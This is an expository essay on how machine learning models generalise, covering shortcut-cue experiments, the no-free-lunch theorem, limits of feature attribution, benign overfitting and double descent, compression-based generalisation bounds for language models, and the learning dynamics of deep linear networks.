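# Studying What Machine Learning Models Are and How They Generalise

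## Studying models in general and explaining single predictions

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote down. Most current models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps governed by adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. Nobody picks the weights by hand, so even the people who built a model can find its behaviour hard to explain. The field of interpretability (also called "explainable AI") developed in response to this problem, and most of its tools explain why a model gave a particular output for a single input. A smaller body of work studies trained models in general, much as a biologist studies a species, and asks what they tend to learn and where they tend to fail.

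A toy example shows how the two aims differ. Suppose a developer trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into groups, on pictures of red circles labelled A and blue squares labelled B, so either colour or shape is enough to predict the label. A user gives the classifier a new red circle and gets the answer A. The user then runs a heat map, a tool that shades each pixel by its influence on the output, and it highlights the circle. The map may be perfectly accurate, but the circle is both red and round, so the user still can't tell how the classifier would label a red square.

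That requires knowing how such networks behave when several cues work equally well. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, using simple shapes on a black background. In the training pictures, colour, shape, scale and orientation always went together, so any one of them was enough to predict the label. They then showed the networks mixed items, such as a shape from one group in the colour of another, and checked which cue the answers followed. The answers followed colour far more than any other cue in all three designs tested: a plain feedforward network, a convolutional network (long the standard design for images) and a vision transformer (a newer one). In the plain network and the transformer, accuracy on every other cue fell to one in three, the same as guessing among three labels. The convolutional network also learned a little from the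 other cues. Ten runs from different random starting weights gave nearly the same ranking.

So the red square most likely gets the answer A, and finding this out didn't require explaining any individual prediction. The same kind of test can reveal more harmful preferences. On photographs of faces, the networks relied on ethnicity more than on gender or age. None of the three fully accounted for their answers, which suggests that the networks also used a cue nobody had labelled.

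### What training leaves open

Training sets the model's weights. The weights start at random values, and an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts them in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model's outputs fit the training examples. The simplest loss is the share of examples the model gets wrong. In practice, developers use smoother versions, so that a small change in the weights changes the loss.

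In the toy case, many settings of the weights bring the loss to zero. Some of these settings classify by colour and others by shape. This is underspecification, where several solutions fit the training data but behave differently on other inputs. Generalisation is how a trained model behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. A new red circle tests it only weakly, because both rules classify it the same way. A red square is out of distribution, meaning that it comes from a different source or mix than the training data, and the two rules classify it differently. Which rule a learner favours depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well.

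An inductive bias is specific to a learner and how it learns. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks on pairs of cues that agreed, then checked which cue a simple readout could recover from inside the network. Colour was easier to recover than shape, and shape was easier than texture, the same order as before training. But Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, found a moderate preference for shape over colour in Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o. These large models handle both text and images, and they were given the examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. For example, a model was shown a green cube called a "dax" and a yellow sphere called a "fep", and then had to name a yellow cube. The preference for shape was usually stronger with pictures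 than with written descriptions, where it shifted towards whichever feature the description mentioned first. A finding about small networks trained from scratch therefore doesn't automatically apply to a large model.

### Why every learner needs a bias

No learner can simply follow the data without any bias, and a counting argument shows why. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses the example of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal is tasty from whether it is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not. These three yes-or-no features make 2³ = 8 possible bowls. A classifier labels each bowl tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible classifiers, or Boolean functions of three inputs.

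Now suppose the learner has tried six of the eight bowls, none of them tasty, and the two it has not tried are both hot and bright. Each known label halves the number of classifiers that still fit, and 256 halved six times leaves four:

| Hot, bright, not reeking | Hot, bright, reeking | A rule that fits all six known bowls |
|---|---|---|
| not tasty | not tasty | No bowl is tasty |
| not tasty | tasty | Only hot, bright, reeking bowls are tasty |
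| tasty | not tasty | Only hot, bright bowls that don't reek are tasty |
| tasty | tasty | All hot, bright bowls are tasty |

All four rules fit the six bowls equally well. Many people would pick "no bowl is tasty" because it is the simplest, and that preference is an inductive bias. It may be sensible, but it did not come from the data. Any procedure that returns an answer has to choose somehow. Realistic amounts of extra data don't remove the problem. With twenty yes-or-no features there are 1,048,576 possible inputs, so after a learner has seen a million labelled inputs, 48,576 remain unlabelled and 2 to the power of 48,576 classifiers still fit.

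Whichever of the four rules the learner picks, it gets both unseen bowls right in one of the four possible worlds, one right in two worlds, and neither right in the last. Its average error is therefore one half, the same as guessing by coin flip. This is a small example of the no-free-lunch theorem: averaged over all possible problems, with every problem counted equally, all learners do equally well on inputs they have not seen. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) also presents a version that needs no averaging, in which every learner has some task on which it probably does badly while another learner does perfectly.

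Practitioners often choose between methods by cross-validation, which means holding back part of the data and keeping the method that does best on it. David Wolpert, who proved the original theorem in the 1990s, points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that always keeping the *worst* method would do just as well on average over all problems. Nobody does this, and the reason must be some belief about which problems tend to arise. According to Wolpert, performance is determined by how well the learner is aligned with the problems it meets.

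Researchers disagree about how much this should worry anyone. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to counting all problems equally, because doing so assumes that learning is impossible. If every labelling is equally likely, the seen bowls carry no information about the unseen ones. They argue that the result supports only a more modest lesson, that a learner which takes in only data must have a bias built in. Goldblum and colleagues add evidence that real datasets have far more structure than random ones, and that neural networks share a bias towards structure. When they reshaped tables of advertising clicks and flight delays into images, networks designed for photographs still fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones.

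Wolpert anticipated arguments of this type, answering that anyone who appeals to simplicity has assumed something about the world. That seems right, and it is compatible with Goldblum and colleagues, who argue that the assumption holds for the problems people care about. Either way, a model's behaviour on new inputs depends on its bias as well as its data, and the bias can't be inferred from the data, so researchers have to measure it.

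### Models as objects of study

Been Kim, who worked at Google's AI research group, Google Brain, is the researcher most associated with this programme. In a 2019 interview with Quanta Magazine, *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*, Kim split interpretability into two branches. In interpretability for science, researchers study a network by running experiments on it. In interpretability for responsible AI, they try only to understand enough to use the tool safely, just as someone with a good manual can use a chainsaw without knowing how the engine works. At the time, Kim worked mostly on interpretability for responsible AI. Her best-known tool, TCAV, measures how much a human concept such as "stripes" affects an output such as "zebra".

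By 2022 the emphasis had moved towards studying models in general. In the abstract of a keynote at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, Kim argued that researchers also need to study AI machines "as scientific objects", both alone and together with people (ICLR's *Beyond interpretability*). AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) describes examples from the talk. People see a whole triangle when only its three corners are drawn, and networks do something similar, but only once they have learned to generalise in training. Kim's team also studied AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess system, which learned by playing itself and never saw a human game. They found many human chess concepts inside it and could show when in training each appeared. These findings describe the kind of player that training produced, but don't explain why AlphaZero made a particular move.

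Part of the motive for studying models in general was that the tools for explaining single predictions had proved unreliable. In *Been Kim*, an essay written shortly before 2023, Kim reports that explanations of an untrained network looked just like explanations of a trained one, and that a small change to the input could alter the explanation without changing the output. Kim then gives an example of general knowledge correcting a single explanation, in which a network's heat map of an elephant picture traces the animal's outline. Researchers in Tübingen had found that networks of this type rely more on texture than on shape, so the map may be marking the edge of a patch of skin, even though a viewer would naturally conclude that the network relies on shape.

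The elephant example is more useful as a caution than as a fact about networks in general. According to *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026), a network's measured preference for shape or texture changes with the training data and the test's design, and a network that answers by texture may still carry information about shape. Kim went further in a later paper with Hewitt and Geirhos, *Position: We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), which starts from the premise that machines and humans have different concepts and concludes that people will need new words for the machine ones.

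There is also a mathematical reason for distrusting some popular explanations. Kim is among the researchers behind it: Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examined methods that give each input feature a score for its part in an output. Two of the most common, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, satisfy a condition called completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its output on some baseline, such as an all-black image. (They also satisfy a condition called linearity, by which a feature that acts independently of the rest gets the score it would get on its own.)

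An attribution method can satisfy completeness without showing how a model responds to a small change in its input. Take a model *f* with a single input, a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1. There is only one score, so completeness requires it to equal *f*(1) − *f*(0). Suppose that difference is 1. The output could rise steadily from 0 to 1, or it could climb to 2 halfway along and be falling again when the input reaches 1. The score is the same in both cases, but a slightly larger input would raise the output of the first model and lower the output of the second.

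Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem extends to any reasonably rich class of models, including neural networks. A user who relies on such scores can't be sure of beating random guesses about whether a feature pushes the output up or down, or whether it matters at all near the input in question. There are exceptions, such as linear models. They suggest changing the feature and running the model again, many times over, which is similar to showing the classifier a red square.

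### From one output to a whole system

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook describe current practice as divide and conquer, with a separate tool for each user and situation. They argue that a user can't combine the resulting explanations to understand how the whole model works or predict what it will do in a new setting.

Their main example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. Researchers stuck a paper note with the word "phone" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A heat map would correctly highlight the note, but it would not explain why CLIP relied on the note and ignored the fruit. Researchers studying the inside of the network found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake expected. Somebody who thought of the paper note could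 have found the failure without examining the network's internals. But knowing about the units gives researchers a reason to try the note, and that matters because nobody can test every possible input. The example supports Kästner and Crook's claim that systematic study finds things that large numbers of heat maps miss. It gives weaker support to their further claim that the study has to be of internal mechanisms.

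In *Model Science*, Biecek and Samek (2025) propose a discipline in which researchers probe one trained model with many datasets, some of them synthetic. They contrast this with data science, which they describe as fitting many models to one fixed dataset. They divide the work into verification, explanation, control and the design of interfaces, and they rank verification tests on a scale of increasing severity. At the lowest levels, a developer tests the model on its own training data, or on held-back data from the same source. Higher levels use data from another time, region or device, then deliberate attacks by someone who sees only the outputs, and finally attacks by someone with full access to the model. Biecek and Samek complain that few models ever face the upper levels.

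They still study one particular model, and a complete account of it might explain little about the next one. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, want to study the process that produces models. They grant that asking why a model gave a certain output for a certain input can be useful, but think a more scientific question would be "why did the model develop this behavior?" They argue that an account of the training process applies to any model the process produces, not just to one set of weights. Researchers who take this approach must also decide what counts as noise. Anyone who averages over networks with different random starting weights has already assumed that the details of each network don't belong in the explanation. Biderman and colleagues would judge progress by whether researchers can predict, redirect and eventually design what training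 produces.

### What explanations of single predictions are good for

None of these critics wants to abandon explanations of single outputs. Kästner and Crook regard the two approaches as complementary, and think the effort of studying a whole system may only be justified when the stakes are high. Someone who has been refused a loan wants to know what they could change to get a different answer, not what inductive biases neural networks have, and some methods look for such changes. Biderman and colleagues mention product assurance, user satisfaction and legal compliance as uses for such explanations. A doctor may want to check whether a cancer model responds to the features a pathologist would look for or to a bluish tint in the image that is unrelated to the disease.

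Explanations of single predictions can also help researchers spot possible flaws in a model. Biecek and Samek recall a classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies until LIME, a tool that fits a simple approximation to the model around one input, showed that it was relying on the snow in the background. Another image classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright tag that appeared in many of the horse photographs. In both cases, explanations of particular images exposed a flaw that was not apparent from accuracy scores. Researchers can then test whether the first classifier treats snow as a sign of wolf in general by showing it huskies in snow and wolves on grass. Tools for explaining single predictions can therefore contribute to the general study, as long as researchers treat what they find as hypotheses to test.

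### The views and the questions that divide them

Researchers who study models in general disagree about what models are. Some see them as flexible learners biased toward simple functions, and expect that bias to explain much of how models generalise. Others think a model makes sense only in light of its training history, or see it as a set of mechanisms to reverse-engineer. Still others think a model's characteristic failures follow from the task its developers trained it on. Researchers also disagree about AI assistants. Some describe an assistant as a character that a language model plays, and others as a system that has learned to seek reward, the score it received in training.

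These views overlap in places, and a person can hold several of them. They come apart on four questions:

- Does the preference for simple functions come from the network's architecture, from the optimiser or from the data?
- Do models learn general rules, or collections of shortcuts that happen to work on the training data?
- Do separate training runs produce the same kind of model?
- Can a general science of models predict how the next one will behave, and does anyone need such a science?

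## The view that models are flexible learners with a preference for simple functions

On one view, a neural network can represent almost any function but tends to learn simple ones, and this combination explains most of how it generalises. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University, argues for this view in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). He disputes the common belief that neural networks break the ordinary rules of statistics.

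### The puzzle of random labels

This view owes a lot to a single experiment. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They replaced all the training labels with random ones, so nothing in a picture could predict its label. The networks still learned the training labels perfectly, with the same settings used for the real labels, but they misclassified 90% of new images, the same as random guessing. When the same kinds of network were trained on the real labels, they fitted the training data and also classified new images well.

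Classical learning theory has trouble explaining why networks that can memorise random labels still generalise when trained on real ones. It guarantees that if the set of functions a learner can choose from is small enough relative to the amount of data, whichever function the learner picks will do about as well on new inputs as on the training examples. Theorists measure the size of the set by its ability to fit arbitrary labels. One such measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs that the set can label in every possible way. If a network can memorise random labels for a whole dataset, its set of functions is far too large for the guarantee to be useful.

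Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the same training procedure did reach functions that fit the random labels, so it doesn't help to reply that training only ever reaches a small part of the set. Regularisation, the extra devices that developers use to discourage complicated solutions, doesn't explain the networks' success either. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the usual devices, accuracy on real images fell only slightly.

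### Soft inductive bias

Wilson first distinguishes two kinds of inductive bias. A restriction bias rules out some functions. For example, a convolutional network has to process a patch of an image the same way wherever the patch appears. A soft inductive bias allows every function but favours some over others.

Wilson's running example is a polynomial, a curve of the form

*f*(*x*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*x*² + … + *w*ⱼ*x*ʲ

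The weights *w* are the numbers to learn, and a higher order (a larger *j*) allows a wigglier curve. Textbooks use polynomials to warn against flexibility. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) includes a typical example, in which the data come from a cubic curve plus a little noise. A curve of order eight passes closer to the training points than a cubic does, but predicts new points worse. The usual remedy is to lower the order.

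Wilson keeps the high-order polynomial but adds a penalty that grows with the order of each term. Training minimises the misfit to the data plus the sum of γʲ*w*ⱼ² over all the terms, where γ is a number greater than 1. With γ = 2, a weight of 1 adds 2 to the penalty if it is on *x* and 1,024 if it is on *x*¹⁰. If the points fall on a straight line, many high-order curves pass through all of them, but the penalty makes training favour the line. If the data wiggle, training still uses the higher terms, because they reduce the misfit by more than they add to the penalty.

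Wilson compared polynomials of order 2, order 15, and order 15 with the penalty, on problems of varying complexity and with varying amounts of data. The penalised polynomial did as well as or better than the other two in every case. It also didn't require anyone to guess in advance how complicated the data would be, as a fixed low order does.

Nobody writes such a penalty into an ordinary neural network, so the preference has to come from somewhere else. Wilson suggests that simple solutions take up more of the space of possible weights. Some solutions are "flat", meaning that the weights can change quite a lot without raising the loss. A flat solution takes fewer digits to specify, which makes it easier to compress, and in larger networks flat solutions fill a larger share of the space. Singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, offers a more careful way to measure that volume. Wilson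 concludes that the optimiser isn't essential, citing experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fitted the data. Vardi's survey instead emphasises the optimiser.

### Benign overfitting and double descent

A model shows benign overfitting when it can fit pure noise perfectly but still generalises well on structured data. Wilson's polynomial does this. With order 150 and a heavy weight on fitting the data, it follows a simple trend smoothly, follows a complicated one reasonably well, and passes through every point of pure noise.

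Wilson also reports a closer match to the original experiment, from earlier work with Pavel Izmailov. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that starts from a probability distribution over functions, usually one that favours smooth functions, and updates it on the data. Trained on CIFAR-10 with a growing share of altered labels, it fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, and its accuracy on new images declined steadily as the share grew. Neural networks behave the same way, so whatever explains benign overfitting can't be special to them.

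Sterkenburg and colleagues describe an analysis by Bartlett and co-authors that shows how, in some linear models and simplified two-layer networks, the learned function can pass through wrong labels without doing worse elsewhere. The function is the sum of a smooth part, which does the predicting, and a set of narrow spikes, which reach the noisy points and hardly affect the predictions in between.

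Double descent describes how error on new data changes as a model gets larger. The error first falls, because the model captures more of the pattern, and then rises, as the model starts to fit noise. Textbooks used to describe only this classical U-shaped curve. But once the model is large enough to fit the training data perfectly, making it larger brings the error down again.

A small linear model shows why extra weights can help. Suppose a model has two weights and a single training example, which requires *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 2. The pairs (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1) all fit perfectly. If gradient descent, the standard optimiser, starts from (0, 0), it changes both weights by the same amount at every step and so ends at (1, 1). The sum of squares there is 2, the smallest of any perfect fit, compared with 4 for (2, 0) and 34 for (5, −3). With ten weights instead of two, each would end at 0.2 and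 the sum of squares would fall to 0.4. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (Lafon and Thomas, 2021) proves that, in linear models with more weights than examples, gradient descent finds the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squares if it starts from zero and takes small enough steps.

This also explains the peak in the middle of the curve. When there are exactly as many weights as examples, there is normally only one perfect fit, and it has to fit the noise even if that requires extreme weights. With more weights than examples, there are many perfect fits, so a preference among them can start to matter. In Wilson's linear example, each input feature is the right answer plus some noise. A model that puts small weights on many such features averages most of the noise away.

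Wilson finds the same curve in an image network called ResNet-18 as its layers get wider. Effective dimensionality, Wilson's term for the number of directions in weight space that the data determine, rises until the network fits the training data perfectly and then falls, as does the test error. Wilson traces double descent back to papers from 1989, and notes that the 2019 paper that made it famous also found it in random forests, which are collections of decision trees.

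### A guarantee based on compression

So far this is an account of why simple solutions might win. The statistical view also has a theorem that connects them with performance on new data, which Wilson calls the countable hypothesis bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + Δ × √[ (log 1/*P*(*h*) + log 1/δ) / 2*n* ]

where the logarithms are natural ones and

- *h* is the function that training produced, and its true error is its average error on new inputs from the same source as the training data;
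- *n* is the number of independent training examples;
- Δ is the range of possible errors, which is 1 if errors run from 0 to 1;
- *P*(*h*) is the prior, a share of a total of 1 that somebody assigned to *h* before seeing the data;
- δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails.

The proof starts with a standard inequality that limits the chance that any one function, picked in advance, has a misleadingly low training error. But training searches through a huge number of functions, and one of them might have a low training error by luck. The proof therefore divides the accepted risk, δ, among the functions, giving each function *h* a share of *P*(*h*) times δ. Functions with a smaller share get a looser guarantee. The shares add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the guarantee holds for all the functions at once, including whichever one training finds.

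In practice, researchers choose a prior *P* that favours short descriptions. If a trained model *h* compresses to a file of *C* bits, then log 1/*P*(*h*) is at most *C* log 2 + 2 log *C*. The formula includes the size of the compressed file but not the number of weights.

For a model that compresses to one million bits, with errors between 0 and 1 and 99% confidence, the file contributes about 693,175 to the numerator and the confidence level only 4.6. With 100 million independent examples, the gap between training error and true error is at most about 0.059. With 100,000 examples the formula gives 1.86, which researchers call a vacuous bound because an error can't exceed 1 anyway. Halving the bound takes four times as many examples or a file about a quarter of the size.

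The formula also gives different results for networks trained on real and random labels. A network that has memorised random labels from ten classes must in effect store them, at about 3.3 bits each. Its file therefore grows in proportion to the number of examples, and the formula gives a gap of at least 1.07 however many there are. A network that has found a real pattern can have a much smaller file. This is Wilson's answer to Zhang and colleagues, who had asked for a precise measure by which such enormous networks count as simple.

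A test set is the better choice for simply measuring a model's error. By the same inequality, 10,000 fresh labelled examples would limit the gap to about 0.015 with 99% confidence. The compression bound is interesting because it uses only the training data and the size of the file, so a tight bound helps explain why the model generalises. According to Wilson, such a bound has guaranteed with 95% confidence that a network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

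### Bounds for language models

Language models are harder to cover with generalisation bounds, partly because they can have billions of weights and partly because of how developers score them. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is the number of bits needed to encode the token that actually comes next. Guessing evenly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits, but the loss has no upper limit because a model can give the right token a probability close to zero. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) solved this by mixing a little even guessing into every prediction, which caps the loss.

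They also needed extreme compression. They trained a version of GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights, in which only a small set of numbers could vary, and obtained a bound of 12.12 bits per token. This was the first non-vacuous bound for a large language model, but it was far from tight, and the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text. For the ordinary GPT-2 small, the same method gave a vacuous bound of 70.76 bits per token, while that model's actual loss on held-out text was 4.35.

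The weakness was that each document counted as one example. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, derived a bound that counts tokens instead, even though the tokens in a document depend on one another. That gave them so much more data that rounding off the weights of existing models was compression enough. For the LLaMA2 models, which Meta released in 2023, they rounded each weight to two bits:

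| Model | Bound (bits per token) | Even guessing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 774 million weights | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion weights | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights | 6.39 | 14.97 |

These models write good text, and the bounds reflect more than common word pairs. The same method gave a best bound of 10.5 bits for simple statistical models that predict each token from the few before it. The researchers also trained small models on number sequences and then rounded the weights more and more coarsely. The models lost the ability to reproduce random sequences much sooner than sequences generated by a rule, as one would expect if rules take less room to store.

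The move to tokens limited the newer guarantee to contexts that appeared in the training text, with the next token drawn afresh. The researchers argue that the guarantee is still informative, since most contexts allow many continuations. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of the quantity that the guarantee bounds had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks.

In the table, the larger models within each family have looser bounds, because their files grow while the data stay the same. That fits poorly with Wilson's claim that larger models have a stronger tendency to compress. The 2023 bounds improved only slightly with size, from 12.12 bits to between 11.95 and 12.10. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, 2025) increased the data along with the model, at about 20 tokens per weight, which is roughly the best use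 of a fixed computing budget. Their bounds improved steadily with size on the Pythia models, a family with public training data. In a typical case, the guaranteed loss is about 2.6 bits above a training loss of 2.9, while guessing would give a loss of nearly 16. So whether larger models get tighter bounds depends a good deal on the compression method and on how much data comes with the extra weights.

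Another complaint is that many of these guarantees cover a compressed copy of a model and not the model people use. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, avoid this problem by using a second, simpler model. Suppose the simpler model has a guaranteed error of at most 10%, and a test on unlabelled data guarantees that the two models disagree on at most 5% of inputs. Then the original model's error is at most 15%. The method leaves the original model unchanged, and Bazinet and colleagues applied it to networks that classify images and product reviews. Other work has extended the approach beyond text prediction. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers training in which a program can check the answers, and *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) covers language models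 that grade outputs.

### Where the guarantee stops

These results apply only to inputs like the training data. In the toy case of red circles and blue squares, a network that sorts by colour and one that sorts by shape get the same bound if their files are the same size. Both bounds can hold, but neither applies to red squares, which are not in the training data.

The preference for simplicity also doesn't determine which rule a network will learn. Wilson's measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function, and that length depends on the programming language. Wilson replies that the difference between two languages is at most the length of a program that translates one into the other. This might be a few kilobytes, which is trivial beside a dataset of terabytes. That is a good defence of the bound, but the programs for "sort by colour"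 and "sort by shape" could easily differ by less than a kilobyte (8,000 bits). Colour might be simpler in one language and shape in another, so the preference for colour that Scimeca and colleagues measured doesn't follow from the theory.

Sterkenburg and colleagues have a more basic objection. The classical theorems are about the set of functions a learner chooses from, whereas the newer explanation relies on the simplicity of the individual function the learner ends up with. They know of no theorem showing that this kind of simplicity leads to good generalisation. The compression bound doesn't show this, because its proof doesn't require the prior to favour short programs. If someone listed a thousand bizarre functions before seeing the data and gave each a thousandth of the prior, any that fit the data would have an excellent generalisation guarantee. For Sterkenburg and colleagues, the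 bound is tight only when the functions that fit the data are also compressible, and that is a substantive assumption about the data.

Wilson would reply that nobody has to believe the assumption, because the bound holds for any prior fixed in advance, and a badly chosen one only makes it loose. This seems right as a defence of the guarantee, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Anyone can check that a particular trained network compresses well. Checking this doesn't tell us why training on real data so often produces such a network. Finzi and colleagues, who work on these bounds, write that their argument gives evidence that a model's complexity is low but doesn't explain why. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks lean more strongly towards compressible solutions.

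Wilson doesn't claim that the bounds explain everything about neural networks either. To account for predictions far from the training data, Wilson uses representation learning, a network's ability to learn which inputs count as similar. Two photographs of faces turned to the same angle may have very different pixels, but a network trained to estimate the angle can learn to treat them as similar. It can then recognise a 60-degree turn after seeing only quite different angles. This helps only if the network has learned the kind of similarity that matters for the new inputs.

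Developers can also build in a soft preference, as in the networks Wilson describes that favour treating rotated inputs consistently. These networks did as well as networks with the symmetry built in as a strict rule on molecules, whose properties don't change when they are rotated, and much better on data where a symmetry held only approximately. But someone had to know beforehand that rotation was the symmetry to favour.

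## The view that a model must be understood through its training

The compression bounds apply to finished networks and do not explain why training produces networks that compress so well. Some researchers look for the answer by following a network's weights and behaviour from the first training step to the last, because they think a trained model can be understood only as the product of that history. Biderman and colleagues describe models as snapshots of a process.

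Proponents of this view cite evidence that studying the middle of a training run can reveal things that other measurements miss. In work on memorisation, checkpoints from partway through a run were better predictors of what the final model would memorise than smaller, fully trained models were. In another study, the total loss curve was smooth even though particular skills improved suddenly, and these gains appeared only when the researchers split the loss by type of example.

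Two research programmes take this view. Learning mechanics borrows its methods from physics and tries to predict coarse facts about training, such as which patterns a network learns first. Singular learning theory comes from statistics and studies the shape of the loss landscape, the surface formed by plotting the loss against all the weights.

### Learning mechanics

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a theory of training is already taking shape and proposes the name "learning mechanics". Mechanics predicts how objects move under forces, and learning mechanics would predict how the weights move under the pull of the loss. Researchers are unusually well placed to study this movement because they know the architecture, the data and the rule for updating the weights, and they can record every weight at every step. It is still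 hard to study because these ingredients interact in complicated ways.

Simon and colleagues give five lines of evidence that such a theory is possible:

- Theorists can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly.
- Very large networks often become easier to describe if one treats them as infinitely large.
- Some coarse measurements follow simple laws. For example, test loss falls predictably as developers add data, computing power and weights.
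- Theorists can separate the effects of different training settings, so that a learning rate (the size of each training step) tuned on a small model also suits a large one.
- Networks with different designs and data often behave alike, and some develop similar internal representations.

The second line of evidence led to a distinction between "lazy" and "rich" training. Simon and colleagues illustrate it by training a network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights had to grow a lot to compensate, and they lined up with the directions that the smaller network used. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. Changing this multiplier can therefore determine whether a network learns new features (rich training) or relies on the random ones it started with (lazy training).

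Bounds like those in the previous section have to hold for whichever function training finds, so they are often loose. In learning mechanics, Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of what typically happens, even without a guarantee. In the lazy case, theorists can treat the network as linear in its weights and calculate its expected error on new data, and the results match experiments closely. Such predictions can fail without warning when their assumptions about the network and the data don't hold. Simon and colleagues accept Wilson's claim that networks favour simple functions, but they want to know how training produces that preference.

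### Why strong patterns come first

The best-understood case is the deep linear network, an ordinary network without the nonlinear steps between its layers. It can compute only what a single linear layer can, but its training is more complex because the weights in different layers multiply one another.

The smallest example has one input *x* and two weights, and its output is *w*₂*w*₁*x*. Suppose the right answer is *sx*, and write *a* for the product *w*₁*w*₂, so that training should bring *a* up to *s*. If the inputs are scaled so that *x*² averages 1, the loss is ½(*s* − *a*)². Gradient descent with very small steps then changes the weights at these rates:

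d*w*₁/d*t* = *w*₂(*s* − *a*)  and  d*w*₂/d*t* = *w*₁(*s* − *a*)

By the product rule, *a* changes at the rate (*w*₁² + *w*₂²)(*s* − *a*). If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, and the square of each is *a*. That gives

d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

The factor *a* on the right makes learning slow while *a* is close to zero. Then *a* climbs quickly, and it levels off as it approaches *s*. Starting from a small value *a*₀, it reaches half of *s* at time log(*s*/*a*₀ − 1) / (2*s*).

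Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the general case, with many inputs and outputs. The correlations between inputs and outputs break up into separate patterns, each with a strength *s*, and under certain conditions each pattern follows the equation above independently of the rest. Suppose a network has to list the properties of various animals and plants. The division between animals and plants is a strong pattern because it predicts many properties, while the difference between a robin and a canary is a weak one because it predicts only a few.

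Take a strong pattern with *s* = 4 and a weak one with *s* = 1, both starting from 0.01:

| Time | Strong pattern learned | Weak pattern learned | Remaining squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 1% | 16.9 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 4% | 4.9 |
| 1.5 | 99.8% | 17% | 0.69 |
| 2.3 | 100% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 0.001 |

The strong pattern is half learned at time 0.75 and the weak one at 2.3. If both start from 0.0001 instead, the times become 1.3 and 4.6, so smaller starting weights widen the gap between them. When the gap is large enough, the error falls in sudden drops separated by long flat stretches. The flat stretches occur near saddle points, where the slope of the loss is zero but the loss can still decrease in some direction.

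The network learns one pattern before the other because it has two layers. A one-layer network with the same inputs follows the equation d*a*/d*t* = *s* − *a*, and it has half learned both patterns at the same time, *t* ≈ 0.69.

The same equations can be applied to the red circles and blue squares. Suppose each cue has its own pair of weights, again starting with a product of 0.01, and the colour signal is twice as large as the shape signal. Both cues reduce the same error, and learning stops once the error is gone. By then colour supplies about 93% of the output and shape about 7%, so the network will classify a red square by its colour. With one layer the split would be 80 to 20. The two-layer network relies almost entirely on colour even though the colour signal is only twice as large, and Scimeca and colleagues found a similar reliance on one cue in real networks. But we can't use the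 toy model to determine whether colour is the larger signal in a given set of pictures.

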